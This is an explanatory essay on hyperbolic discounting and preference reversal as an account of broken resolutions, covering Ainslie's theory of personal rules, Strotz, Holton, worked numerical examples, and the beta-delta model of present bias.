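# Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal as an explanation of broken resolutions

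## What a broken resolution is, and how a preference can reverse with time

Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in how people and animals value future rewards. A reward loses value quickly over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that, so its value climbs steeply just before it arrives. As a result, someone who prefers the larger, later of two rewards when both are far off can come to prefer the smaller, earlier one when it is close. This switch is called a preference reversal. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that preference reversals underlie addiction, procrastination and much else that people do against their own plans, and that willpower is a technique people develop for coping with them.

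Economists came to the subject by asking whether people stick to their spending plans, and psychologists came to it by studying how people and animals divide their choices between two sources of reward. Philosophers took it up much earlier. Plato's Socrates denied that anyone who believes a better course is available will continue with a worse one, and philosophers have argued ever since about people who seem to do so.

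### Broken resolutions and akrasia

A smoker decides on Sunday night to give up cigarettes. On Wednesday a colleague offers her one, and she takes it. She knows that smoking is as dangerous as it was on Sunday.

The philosopher Richard Holton describes a smoker much like her in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003). She prefers giving up for good soon to not giving up, but just before any particular cigarette she prefers smoking it to resisting it. She can seemingly have both, since one cigarette will do little harm and leaves her free to stop afterwards. But the same reasoning applies to every later cigarette. If she acts on her strongest desire each time, she never stops, even if she wants to give up more than she wants any single cigarette.

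In a footnote, Holton adds that the second preference has to be local. A person who always preferred smoking each cigarette to resisting it, and who also wanted to give up, would have added up her preferences wrongly. Holton's smoker changes her preference when a cigarette is close, and Holton cites Ainslie's hyperbolic curves as the standard description of that change.

On Sunday the smoker formed a resolution, which is an intention formed partly to withstand contrary desires that the person expects to have later. Most intentions don't have this purpose. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and goes to another on a whim is at worst fickle. The smoker, by contrast, foresaw that she would want cigarettes, resolved not to smoke partly to withstand that desire, and then gave in to it.

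She may also have acted against her better judgment, a different failing that philosophers call akrasia. On Donald Davidson's influential definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), a person is akratic if she acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Holton separates the two failings with an example of two meat-eaters. Both think that all the arguments favour giving up meat, but they go on eating it, so both are akratic. One has repeatedly vowed to stop and has succumbed each time to a steak. The other cheerfully admits the inconsistency and has never intended to stop. Only the first has broken a resolution, and Holton thinks that only the first is weak-willed in the ordinary sense.

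A person can also break a resolution without akrasia. On Wednesday the smoker may persuade herself that one cigarette after a hard morning is, on balance, fine. When she then smokes it, she breaks her resolution but does what she judges best at that moment. Holton came to think this was common. Liberman (2016) recounts in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that Holton's later book treats temptation as something that often shifts a person's judgment.

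It is less clear than Holton first supposed which of these failings should be called "weakness of will". May and Holton later ran experiments on the ordinary notion and concluded that it is probably a cluster concept, with several factors affecting whether people apply it. Whichever failing gets the name, the distinction matters a good deal to the discounting theory, because a change of preference over time naturally explains a broken resolution but much less obviously explains akrasia. Scott-Kakures presses this point in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*. Hyperbolic curves describe a person whose preferences at one time conflict with her preferences at another, whereas the akratic drinker reaches for the bottle at the same moment as he judges it the worse option.

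Scott-Kakures illustrates the theory with the writer John Cheever, who woke at three in the morning sick with guilt about drinking and wrote, "And yet each noon I reach for the whiskey bottle." Cheever plainly wanted different things at three and at noon. We can't tell from the sentence whether he still judged whiskey the worse choice at noon. The discounting theory can apply either way, because its formulas describe what a person prefers and have no separate term for what she judges best.

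### Two discount functions

A discount function is a rule for how much a reward is worth now, given its delay. The standard one in economics is exponential. If *A* is what the reward would be worth immediately, *D* is the delay, and δ is the fraction of value that survives each unit of delay, then the present value *V* is

$$V = A\,\delta^{D}$$

The hyperbolic function, in its simplest form, is

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

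where a larger *k* means a more impatient person. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, set out both, and add that the choices of people and animals fit the hyperbola better. They also describe a compromise popular among economists, which keeps the exponential and adds extra weight for whatever is immediate.

For example, suppose a smaller-sooner reward (SS) is 60, a larger-later reward (LL) of 100 arrives one day after it, and *k* is 1 per day. When SS is available immediately, it is worth its full 60. LL is still a day away, so it is worth 100/(1+1), or 50, and the person takes SS. One day earlier, SS is a day away and worth 60/2, or 30, while LL is two days away and worth 100/3, or about 33.3. At that point the person prefers LL and would plan to wait for it.

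The ranking flips when the two values are equal. If SS is *t* days away, this happens when 60/(1+*t*) = 100/(2+*t*), which gives *t* = 0.5. Half a day before SS arrives, both rewards are worth 40. The ranking flips because an extra day of waiting reduces the value of SS by a larger proportion than the value of LL. When the delay to SS increases from zero to one day, its denominator doubles from 1 to 2, while LL's increases only by half, from 2 to 3.

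Suppose instead that value halves with each day of delay, which is exponential discounting with δ = 0.5.

| Time until SS | SS, hyperbolic | LL, hyperbolic | SS, halving daily | LL, halving daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 | 20 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 day | 30 | 33.3 | 30 | 25 |
| Half a day | 40 | 40 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| None | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The exponential discounter also values the pair at 60 and 50 when SS is immediate. A day earlier, her values are 30 and 25. Each extra day of delay halves both values, so SS stays ahead by six to five however far off the pair is, and her preference never reverses. She is impatient enough to take SS on the day, and she would have picked it a month in advance. She has no resolution to break, because she never preferred waiting. A second exponential discounter, whose rewards lose only a tenth of their value for each day of delay, would compare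 60 with 90 and wait for LL. Her preference would also be the same at every distance.

Impatience and inconsistency are therefore separate properties. The appendix to *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* expresses the difference mathematically. Impatience is the size of the discount rate, which is the proportion of value lost per unit of delay. Inconsistency is a change in that rate as the delay grows. The exponential rate is constant, while the hyperbolic rate is *k*/(1+*kD*), which in the example falls from 1 per day at no delay to 0.5 at one day and 0.1 at nine days.

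Hyperbolic discounting produces temporary preferences only for some combinations of amounts and delays, and how long they last depends on how close the two amounts are. If the smaller-sooner reward (SS) is cut to 45, the person prefers the larger-later reward (LL) even at the last moment, when LL is valued at 50. If SS is raised to 90, the preference reverses earlier, eight days before SS is available.

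Preferences can also reverse under exponential discounting, so a reversal alone does not prove that the curve is a hyperbola. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that two exponential curves can cross if SS loses value faster than LL does. Suppose SS keeps 50 percent of its value for each day of delay and LL keeps 55 percent. If SS is worth 60 and LL 55 when SS is immediate, then a day earlier SS is worth 30 and LL 30.25, so LL is preferred. This explanation requires two discount rates, while the hyperbola requires only one.

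### Strotz's question

The economist Robert Strotz raised the underlying problem two decades before Ainslie's early papers on it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who makes the best plan she can for using a fixed stock of goods over some period. He concluded that if she is free to reconsider later, she generally will not follow the plan, even if everything she expected about her future desires and means turns out to be true.

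Preferences can reverse because the discount may depend on how far away a date is, rather than on the date itself. Strotz might give extra weight to champagne next September 26 because it is Strotz's birthday, or because the date is near. The birthday is fixed, but its nearness changes as time passes, so Strotz might abandon a plan based on nearness even if nothing unexpected happens.

Strotz then worked out which discount functions avoid the problem. The best plan today spreads the stock so that a little extra consumption would add the same discounted satisfaction at every date. When the person plans again later, the same condition applies, but every date is now closer and has a new weight. She will keep to the old plan only if the remaining dates have the same weights relative to one another as before. If she is dividing her spending between 1957 and 1958, for instance, she must weigh the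 two years against each other in 1957 as she did in 1956. This holds at every date only if value falls by a constant proportion per unit of time, as it does only under an exponential discount function.

Ainslie (2012) observes in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that Strotz did not commit to a particular alternative. But Strotz did identify functions that overvalue the near future, and noticed that they lead people to resolve to save more from next month or to quit smoking "after the week-end". Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in a person with such preferences, so long as she takes the coming conflict between them into account. She can commit herself in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, or reject any plan she knows she will not carry out.

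### What a discounting explanation has to establish

Strotz's proviso that expectations come true also applies when discounting is used to explain the smoker's behavior on Wednesday. Her preference must have changed without new information. Ainslie similarly defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's usual standards, in the absence of new information about its value. If the smoker had read on Tuesday that her brand was harmless, that information would explain her change of mind. If she had claimed to want to stop just to please her husband, without meaning it, there would have been no earlier preference to reverse.

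Scott-Kakures quotes an informal demonstration of Ainslie's in which a room full of people choose between a cheque for $100 now and one for $200 in three years. More than half usually take the $100. When the choice is between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, virtually everyone picks the $200. This is a static reversal, a difference between answers given on the same day about near and far pairs of rewards. In a dynamic reversal like the smoker's, the same person re-ranks the same dated rewards as time passes. A static reversal makes a dynamic one likely if people's discount functions don't change, but the demonstration doesn't observe whether anyone's preference changes after six years.

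The theory also requires that nearness cause the change in preference, and there are serious alternative explanations. By Wednesday the cigarette is close, but she can also see and smell it, and she may be tired. Story and colleagues reviewed the health research and concluded that cues and changes of motivational state often trigger the acts that go against people's intentions. The hyperbolic formula has no term for either. A cue alone can reverse the preference of the patient exponential discounter, whose rewards lose a tenth of their value each day. When SS is immediate, she values it at 60 and the later reward at 90. If the smell of smoke raises the value of SS to 95, she takes it, even though her discounting is still exponential. If she had caught the same smell a day earlier, she would have preferred SS then too, by 85.5 to 81. Her preference changes with the smell, while a hyperbolic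 discounter's would change with the delay, so a fair test has to vary the delay and keep the cues constant.

Ainslie (2008), in *Procrastination*, replies that people put things off even when there is hardly anything to be aroused about. Ainslie's own example is adding up columns of figures, starting with the ones that look likely to come out round. It is hard to see how appetite could explain that. But hyperbolic discounting is not the only other possible explanation. *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) offers a model in which nearness matters because a person has limited attention for looking ahead. When the choice is near, her attention may run out before it reaches the later benefit, so she leaves that benefit out of the comparison.

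The explanation must also connect the changed preference to the lapse, the single choice that breaks the resolution. Story and colleagues point out that unhealthy behaviour often becomes habitual with repetition, and that a cue can set off the habit even after the person's goals have changed. A woman who finds that she has lit a cigarette while talking on the phone has lapsed without comparing any rewards. A meta-analysis that Story and colleagues cite found that smokers discount money more steeply than non-smokers, by a moderate 0.57 standard deviations. This correlation doesn't show that preference reversals cause lapses, because steepness is impatience, and an exponential discounter who halves a reward's value for each day of delay is also steep but does not reverse her preferences. Scott-Kakures similarly questions whether the curve explains Cheever's noon drinking or merely represents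 it. That doubt would weaken if someone could measure a person's curve on one set of choices and use it to predict when she will give in on another.

Ainslie himself treats preference reversal as only half of what goes wrong. *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (Ainslie, 2013) argues that the addict and her neighbour both feel strong temptation close up, but only the addict's resistance collapses. With rewards of 60 and 100, both women prefer SS for the last half-day. The neighbour waits anyway, and the curves for that single pair of rewards don't explain why.

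## Ainslie's account: temporary preferences and personal rules as bets

On Ainslie's account, the neighbour waits for the larger-later reward (LL) because she takes today's choice as a sign of how she will choose tomorrow and the day after. Giving in today would make her less confident of getting a series of later rewards.

Ainslie's account goes back to his review of earlier theories in *Specious Reward* (1975). He found that economists had long noticed that people neglect the future but had said little about how this neglect works. William Stanley Jevons wrote that no human mind gives future feelings as much weight as present ones. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk attributed the neglect to a defect of will or a failure to imagine distant goals. Freud set a "pleasure principle" against a "reality principle" but was vague about how the second overcomes the first.

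Ainslie instead proposed a hyperbolic discount curve and a way for people to cope with it, which his 1975 paper called "private side bets". In such a bet, a person stakes her expectation of future self-control against an impulse. Ainslie recounts in *Annotated Bibliography* that the side bets later became "personal rules", and that in 1986 the theory incorporated game theory and took the name picoeconomics (for micro-micro-economics). *Picoeconomics* (1992) gave the first full statement of the theory, and *Breakdown of Will* (2001) gave a shorter one with newer evidence.

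### From pigeons to the curve

The curve came out of work on how pigeons divide their time. Ainslie (2015) retraces the steps. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys, each of which delivered grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. The birds split their pecks in the same proportion as the grain arrived, so a key that paid twice as often got twice as many pecks. When experimenters varied the size of the deliveries, the pecks matched the sizes. When they put a delay between the successful peck and the grain, the pecks were inversely proportional to the delays. Psychologists call this pattern the matching law. For two keys that pay equally often, with amounts *A* and delays *D*, the numbers of pecks *B* satisfy

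$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = \frac{A_1}{A_2}\times\frac{D_2}{D_1}$$

Herrnstein's birds spread thousands of pecks over two continuing sources of food. Ainslie applied the same proportions to a single choice between two one-time rewards. If choice reflects value, the value of a delayed reward should then be proportional to *A*/*D*.

That expression already produces a preference reversal. With the earlier rewards of 60 and 100, one day apart, 60/*D* equals 100/(*D*+1) when SS is a day and a half away, and SS is worth more from then on. But *A*/*D* becomes infinite as the delay reaches zero, so any immediate reward, however small, would beat any delayed one, however large. James Mazur's formula, *A*/(1+*kD*), removes this problem by adding 1 to the denominator, which makes an immediate reward worth exactly its amount. When *k* is 1 per day, this is the same as adding a day to every delay, so the values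 cross half a day before SS instead of a day and a half before.

The matching law doesn't strictly imply any of this, because a bird might divide its pecks between two streams of rewards in that way without valuing single rewards in the same proportions. Single choices therefore needed their own test. In 1981, Ainslie and Herrnstein reported that pigeons came to prefer the longer of two periods of access to grain as the delay to both increased.

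### A market with no manager

Picoeconomics, Ainslie's online overview of his theory, treats a person as a marketplace in which possible behaviours compete for reward. "Reward" here means whatever makes the process it follows more likely to happen again, and it need not be pleasant. Someone who keeps brooding over a failure is getting reward in this sense, although she hates it.

In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso argue that all rewards must compete in a single currency, because a person could never choose between two options that had no common measure. They add that the same midbrain circuits respond to cocaine, juice and winning a dollar.

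The argument about choice shows only that competing behaviours must be compared somewhere, since a person has only one body. The comparison could still be rough or improvised. The theory also risks circularity, because if reward is whatever wins, "people maximise discounted reward" can't be false. Ainslie and Monterosso concede that the formula covers smoking crack. The testable part of the theory is the shape of the discount curve and what follows from it.

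Ainslie thinks temporary preferences lead to conflict, because a person prefers different rewards at different times and learns different behaviours for getting each. He calls the set of behaviours learned for one reward an "interest", as in "the coal interest". An interest can look like a little person with plans of its own, though it isn't one, because only behaviours that get their reward last. Suppose a woman plans every Monday to stay sober and goes out drinking every Friday. Her Monday plans don't get her the reward of staying sober, so she will probably stop making them unless she finds a plan that includes a way to get past Friday. Likewise, if she has told all her friends that she has stopped drinking, she will drink only if she also finds a way to do it unseen.

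Ainslie and Monterosso call the result limited warfare. The interests in drinking and sobriety can't both win on Friday night, but each needs some of what the other protects, so they have something to bargain over. Picoeconomics explains that the interest in getting drunk loses out if it brings the prospect of becoming an alcoholic, and the interest in sobriety loses out if it leaves too little comfort in the present.

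Ainslie and Monterosso contrast this picture with that of Elizabethan writers, who compared the brain to a monarch commanding the muscles and keeping down the rebellious stomach. They think psychologists who speak of an executive in charge of self-control still reason along those lines, and they prefer to compare the brain to a modern state, whose leaders stay in office by brokering between groups. Ainslie's *A Selectionist View of the Ego* similarly likens the ego to Adam Smith's unseen hand, an order that emerges from a market without anyone directing it.

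A person who expects to change her mind can act before it happens. Even some pigeons did this in an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, where a minority of the birds learned to peck a key whose only effect was to keep a small, immediate portion of grain from being offered later. They presumably had no insight into their impulsiveness. When they pecked the key, the larger, delayed portion was worth more to them. People commit themselves by handing over a wallet before a shopping trip, or by telling everyone they have given up smoking. Scott-Kakures notes that the announcement can fail because the smoker may start taking long solitary drives in the country. She can also keep her attention off cigarettes, or cultivate feelings that counter the craving. Unlike most of these devices, personal rules are supposed to hold while the temptation is present and has her full attention.

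### Relief as a reward

An SS reward can also be the quick end, or the postponement, of something unpleasant. Suppose that a visit to the dentist would cause a patient 60 units of misery today, that putting it off would cause her 100 units tomorrow, and that she discounts future misery along the same curve as future rewards. On the day, she compares 60 units with a discounted 50 and stays at home. A day earlier, the discounted values were 30 and 33.3, and she fully intended to go. Staying at home spares her the smaller misery now but brings a larger one tomorrow, so her choice has the same structure as the cigarette problem, with misery in place of reward.

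Rats show the same pattern. In an experiment described in Picoeconomics, they accepted a small early shock to prevent a larger later one, but only if they chose well before the small shock was due. Ainslie and Monterosso cite a similar study of people, in which most participants switched from short, early breaks in an irritating noise to longer, later ones as the wait for the early breaks increased. Ainslie extends the point to people who give in to pressure even though they know that doing so will invite worse pressure later.

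This extends the theory to escapes from boredom, embarrassment and threat. But everyday examples of relief are poor evidence for it, because a person's discomfort usually changes along with the delay.

### Valuing choices in bundles

The neighbour's problem looks different if the same choice comes up every day. Suppose that she will face the 60/100 pair on four successive days, and that she could settle all four choices now, with the first SS reward immediately available. If she takes SS every time, the series is worth

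$$60 + \frac{60}{2} + \frac{60}{3} + \frac{60}{4} = 125$$

If she takes LL every time, each reward comes a day later than the SS reward it replaces, and the series is worth

$$\frac{100}{2} + \frac{100}{3} + \frac{100}{4} + \frac{100}{5} \approx 128.3$$

She prefers SS in the single choice, by 60 to 50, but LL for the series. Valuing a series together is called bundling. It works here because only the first pair is close in time. SS is ahead by 10 in that pair, but LL is ahead by 3.3 in the second pair and by 5 in each of the next two, for a total of 13.3. A three-day series would not have been enough, because LL's leads would have totaled only 8.3.

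| Choices valued together | SS every time | LL every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 110 | 108.3 |
| 4 | 125 | 128.3 |
| 10 | 175.7 | 202.0 |

Under exponential discounting, bundling doesn't change which option is preferred. For the discounter whose rewards halve in value each day, four SS rewards are worth 112.5 and four LL rewards 93.75. The ratio is six to five, the same as it would be for one pair or a thousand. Both values in each later pair are smaller than those in the first by the same factor, so adding the pairs together can't change the ranking.

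Ainslie compares exponential and hyperbolic discounting by adding up the discounted values of a series of rewards. Each reward is 10, the rewards are spaced ten time units apart, and the curves are set so that the first reward, ten units away, is worth 1 on both. Four such rewards are worth 1.111 together under exponential discounting and 2.15 under hyperbolic discounting. Ten are worth hardly more than 1.111 on the exponential curve but 3.08 on the hyperbolic one, because hyperbolic curves have high tails and distant rewards still add appreciably to the total. Ainslie therefore uses the hyperbolic curve to explain both temptation, which comes from its steep part, and the motive for resisting it, which comes from its tail. The calculation assumes that the values of successive rewards simply add, and Ainslie cites behavioural studies in support of that.

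The effect of bundling depends heavily on the amounts. If SS is worth 80 instead of 60, it takes 78 daily choices before the LL series comes out ahead. If SS is worth 90, it takes more than 12,000, or over thirty years' worth. So bundling should help a good deal against lapses when SS is worth much less than LL, and hardly at all when the two are close. In experiments, students and rats chose more patiently when one decision settled several rewards, but the experimenter did the bundling, whereas a smoker's decision today leaves her future choices open.

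### The gap, and the bet that has to close it

Since they stay open, she can consider a third plan, which is to take SS today and LL on the other three days. It is worth

$$60 + \frac{100}{3} + \frac{100}{4} + \frac{100}{5} \approx 138.3$$

This beats both of the consistent plans. She takes the immediate reward that tempts her and plans to be patient about later ones, which don't tempt her yet. This is the "just this once" reasoning that keeps Holton's smoker from ever stopping, and Ainslie treats it as the obvious problem for any theory that explains self-control by choosing in categories. If she follows the best plan afresh each day, she ends up with the SS series, worth 125, which she ranked below 128.3 at the outset.

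So she needs a reason to think that the third plan isn't really available. On Ainslie's account, she gets that reason by predicting her own behavior. She has seen herself make exceptions before, and her best evidence about what she will do tomorrow is what she does today. If she smokes now, she can't simply assume that she will abstain afterwards.

A small model shows how strong the prediction has to be. It is only an illustration, much simpler than anything a real person faces. Let *p* be the chance that she keeps to LL on the later days if she resists today, and *q* the chance that she does so if she lapses. Resisting costs her 10 now, the difference between 60 and 50. The three later LL rewards are worth 78.3 today and the SS rewards they would replace are worth 65, so 13.3 is at stake. Resisting raises her chance of getting that 13.3 from *q* to *p*, and it is worthwhile only if

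$$(p-q)\times 13.3 > 10, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p-q > 0.75$$

This condition is demanding, because today's choice would have to change her chances of abstaining later by more than 75 percentage points. It is easier to meet when she has more choices in view.

| Choices in view | Later gain at stake | *p* − *q* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | more than 1, so impossible |
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.75 |
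| 10 | 36.3 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 73.0 | 0.14 |

The model shows one way the addict and her neighbour could behave differently even with identical discount curves. Suppose the neighbour thinks she will very probably keep resisting if she resists today (*p* = 0.9) and very probably won't if she lapses (*q* = 0.1). With four choices in view, she narrowly favours resisting, and does so. The addict has broken many resolutions, and puts her chances of resisting later at 0.3 if she resists today and 0.1 if she doesn't. That difference is too small to stop her from lapsing, even with ten choices in view. Telling her that smoking is dangerous wouldn't help, because she already knows. She would need to take more future choices into account or have some reason to believe that resisting today would make her much more likely to resist later.

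In this model, the reason to abstain tonight comes from the gap between *p* and *q*, and confidence alone doesn't produce that gap. If a woman is certain that she'll abstain starting tomorrow, whatever she does tonight, *p* and *q* both equal 1, so she has no reason to abstain tonight.

The model's main weakness is that it takes *p* and *q* as given. In Ainslie's theory, a person's predictions about her own behaviour affect that behaviour, so they are partly self-fulfilling. Ainslie and Monterosso observe that the more explicitly someone regards a choice as a test case, the better it predicts her later ones. If she believes that one cigarette would end her resolution, it probably will, and knowing this helps her refuse it. Picoeconomics compares the process to falling asleep, which is easier when people notice that they are drifting off and harder when they notice that they aren't. The economists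 Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later developed a formal model of this kind of self-reputation.

Ainslie accepts that if small changes in self-prediction can change a person's choice, nobody, including that person, can forecast it from her incentives alone. He argues that economists have resisted the theory because they want unique predictions. But this unpredictability also makes the theory hard to test. Unless someone measures the expectations separately and before the choice, one can explain any kept resolution by saying that *p* − *q* was large enough, and any broken one by saying that it wasn't.

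### Successive selves and the prisoner's dilemma

The bet has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here the players are the smoker today and the same smoker over the next three days. Today's smoker values the four outcomes as follows.

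| | LL on later days | SS on later days |
|---|---|---|
| LL today | 128.3 | 115 |
| SS today | 138.3 | 125 |

Whatever happens later, she gains 10 by taking SS today. Tomorrow's smoker will see her own choice the same way. If each of them takes SS for the extra 10, the result is SS throughout, which today's smoker ranks below LL throughout.

Two people who play the game repeatedly can often keep up cooperation, because each can punish the other's defection in the next round. Tomorrow's smoker can't punish today's, who will no longer be there. Ainslie therefore modifies the game so that defection spreads by making further cooperation look like a waste. A recovering alcoholic avoids one drink because, once she has had it, she would no longer believe in her future sobriety, and without that belief she has little reason not to get drunk tonight. A personal rule is then something like a truce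 that no authority enforces. Ainslie's favourite comparison is with the nuclear powers, who have avoided using a single weapon for fear that one use would lead to others.

The comparison also suggests that trust should be easier to lose than to regain. Picoeconomics describes a two-person version in which players could take 100 points for themselves or choose an arrangement that gave 70 to each. Once their choices had stabilized, the experimenters falsely told them that their partner had switched. A reported defection changed the players' later choices much more than a reported act of cooperation did. These were strangers reacting to each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person responds to her own lapses in the same way.

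Scott-Kakures, following Michael Bratman, questions whether abstaining yesterday gives a person any reason to abstain today. Yesterday's abstinence may only be evidence of what she is likely to do, and someone deciding what to do seems to need more than a prediction of her own behaviour. Holton objects on related grounds that people often keep a resolution by not reconsidering it at all.

### Monterosso's problem

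Ainslie thinks direct evidence for such an internal process is hard to get, so he relies on a thought experiment by John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Abstaining today seems pointless. Suppose the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now. Then the cigarette seems harmless, and abstaining again seems hardly worth the effort. Ainslie and Monterosso think she has a motive to abstain only while her future smoking is in doubt. They conclude that today's cigarette must matter as a precedent, rather than through any physical effect on her later choices.

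In the model, the angel makes *p* equal to *q*. The first message sets both to 0 and the second sets both to 1. Either message removes the bet but leaves the temptation.

The thought experiment brings out that the smoker's reasons for refusing this cigarette depend mostly on the ones that come after it, which the single pair of curves misses. But the conclusion about precedent goes too far, because the angel's promise fixes her future smoking and so cuts every connection between today's cigarette and tomorrow's, including physical ones. Suppose her only reason to abstain today were that nicotine tonight would sharpen her craving in the morning. The promise would remove that reason too, and the cigarette would seem just as harmless. The example therefore doesn't distinguish a smoker who treats her choice as a precedent from one who worries about nicotine's physical effects. Separating the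 two would require varying what people believe about a lapse while holding its physical effects constant, as some experiments on relapse have tried to do.

### Exceptions and excuses

If people keep a rule because a lapse would predict more lapses, then an exception that predicts nothing should not weaken that motive. Ainslie's example is a story told by the economist Richard Thaler, who had just won $300 in a football lottery and considered the suggestion that he invest it, which would add $20 a year to his lifetime income. The suggestion sounds absurd, though he might well think it wrong to blow $300 of his salary. Thaler explained this by "mental accounts", separate budgets for different kinds of money. Ainslie asks what stops people from reclassifying any payment they like as a windfall, and answers that a windfall is rare and not of one's own making. Spending it is therefore weak evidence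 of how one will treat next month's pay.

Most exceptions are less clear-cut. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve won't affect her sobriety for the rest of the year. Ainslie points out that the same might be true of her birthday, someone else's birthday, or Saturdays. She is judging her own case when she most wants to allow the drink, and an excuse she would accept every week won't limit her drinking, so a good excuse has to be one she can't use whenever she wants.

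This is why Ainslie emphasizes bright lines, boundaries that stand out from all the others a person might draw. A drinker can use the line between some drinking and none. An overeater has to eat something, and no bright line separates enough food from too much, so she can always renegotiate her limit. In figures Ainslie cites, most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while about five percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. These figures fit his account but are suggestive at best, because hunger returns several times a day whatever a person has resolved, and dieters might do worse for that reason even if their rules were as sharp as the drinker's.

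Alcoholics Anonymous tells its members to admit that they are helpless against drink. Ainslie reads this advice, which sounds like the opposite of willpower, as a warning against arbitrage. On his reading, a member shouldn't use up a little of her credibility on each exception, as people do with ordinary resolutions, because for her every drink puts all her sobriety at stake.

Rules can even make a hyperbolic discounter look like an exponential one. Someone may adopt a rule of discounting future money at the bank's interest rate, and she can keep to it as long as the rate isn't so low that she is constantly tempted to break the rule. Ainslie thinks this is how prudent adults make consistent financial choices. This is reasonable, but it means that choices that fit an exponential curve don't count against the theory, since the person making them may be a hyperbolic discounter with a good rule.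 Ainslie relies here on evidence from animals and young children because they are unlikely to have such rules.

### What rules cost

Personal rules have drawbacks, and Ainslie doesn't think a strong will makes a person rational. A rule gives her more reason to resist temptation by making each lapse do more harm, so if she lapses anyway, she loses more than she would have without the rule.

One result is rigidity. A rule motivates a person most when it is easy to check, so she tends to end up with such rules even when others would be better. Picoeconomics gives the example of a person who follows a strict diet instead of a rule to stop eating when she is no longer hungry. The second rule might well serve her better, but it leaves too much room for argument. She may also come to view each meal mainly as a test she could fail, and get less out of eating. In extreme cases, the rule feels like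 a compulsion from outside her.

A person can also give up on self-control in one area of her life to protect it in others. Suppose that a student resolves to speak up in class and loses her nerve. If she takes this as a sign about her courage in general, then trying again puts her confidence in other situations at risk too. She can protect that confidence by deciding that she just can't talk in class. Ainslie calls such an area a "lapse district". In terms of the bet, she has let *p* fall to the level of *q* in one area to keep it above *q* elsewhere. The decision may be sensible when she makes it, but it is hard to reverse, because within the district she no longer has any credibility to stake. Ainslie thinks that some addictions work like this: the addict gives up on controlling her drug use but remains disciplined at her job.

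Rules also give people a motive not to notice their lapses. If a drinker doesn't count a drink, it doesn't lower her confidence in her rule, so she may avoid counting or decide that wine with food isn't really drinking. This preserves her belief in the rule for a time but makes the rule steadily less effective.

### Resolve, suppression and habit

For decades Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only the keeping of resolutions by self-prediction. Most experimental psychologists meant something different, and in 2021 Ainslie set out to relate the two meanings. He compared a person using willpower to a legislator trying to pass an unpopular measure. The legislator can attach the measure to a larger bill that has more support, or can hold the floor and refuse to recognise opponents. Ainslie calls the psychological form of the first method "resolve" and that of the second "suppression".

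Someone who suppresses an urge avoids weighing it up. She looks away from the chocolate or thinks about something else, as four-year-olds did in Walter Mischel's experiments while trying to hold out for a second marshmallow. Suppression is useful and very common. For example, a person who has decided to jump over a puddle needs to stop reconsidering before her feet leave the ground. But suppression takes effort, which Ainslie attributes mainly to the more interesting things the person could be doing with her attention. It also doesn't last, because every so often she asks herself whether it is still worth the trouble, and then she weighs up the urge after all.

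A person with resolve can admit that she wants the chocolate and still turn it down because she has more at stake in keeping her rule. When she is confident of the rule, this may take no effort. Ainslie cites smokers who keep the Jewish Sabbath and report no urge to smoke that day, despite strong urges on other days, and flight attendants who report the same about flights. The flight attendants are weaker evidence, since a ban keeps them from smoking whether or not they have a rule. Resolve becomes difficult when a plausible excuse is available. William James described a drunkard who had a new reason for every glass, and whose whole effort lay in continuing to call what he was doing by its right name.

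Ainslie denies that habit is a third way of controlling impulses. Some habits are mere routines, like taking the same road to work, and a person can drop one whenever she has a reason to. Once a woman notices that she has lit a cigarette while on the phone, whether she keeps smoking depends on her motives again. Going for a run every morning may look just as automatic, but while missing a day because of a storm does the habit no harm, missing two or three for no reason may end it, even after years of running. Ainslie takes this sensitivity to excuses as the mark of a personal rule, one that has gone unchallenged for so long that the runner no longer thinks about what is at stake.

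The distinction between resolve and suppression suggests a test. When people suppress an urge from moment to moment, activity rises in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. Ainslie expects less of this activity when people make the same patient choice through resolve. In one experiment close to this test, men chose between less attractive erotic pictures immediately and more attractive ones after a few seconds. Those who waited showed less activity in the region when they had been able to bind themselves in advance. But the experimenters provided the means of binding, and as of 2021 Ainslie knew of no one who had made the same comparison with a rule that people enforced on themselves.

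## Economic models of present bias and self-reputation

Ainslie's bet depends on what a person expects of herself, which his theory does not specify. Economists who took up the subject in the 1990s wanted definite predictions about saving, borrowing and delay. They kept the exponential curve and changed it only by giving extra weight to whatever happens now.

### The β-δ model

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took the formula from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how much one generation cares about later ones, and applied it to a single person over time. A reward of amount *A* at delay *D* is worth

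$$V = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } D = 0 \\ \beta\,\delta^{D}A & \text{if } D > 0 \end{cases}$$

As before, δ is the fraction of value that survives each unit of delay. The new term, β, reduces the value of everything later than now by the same proportion. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. Any lower value produces present bias.

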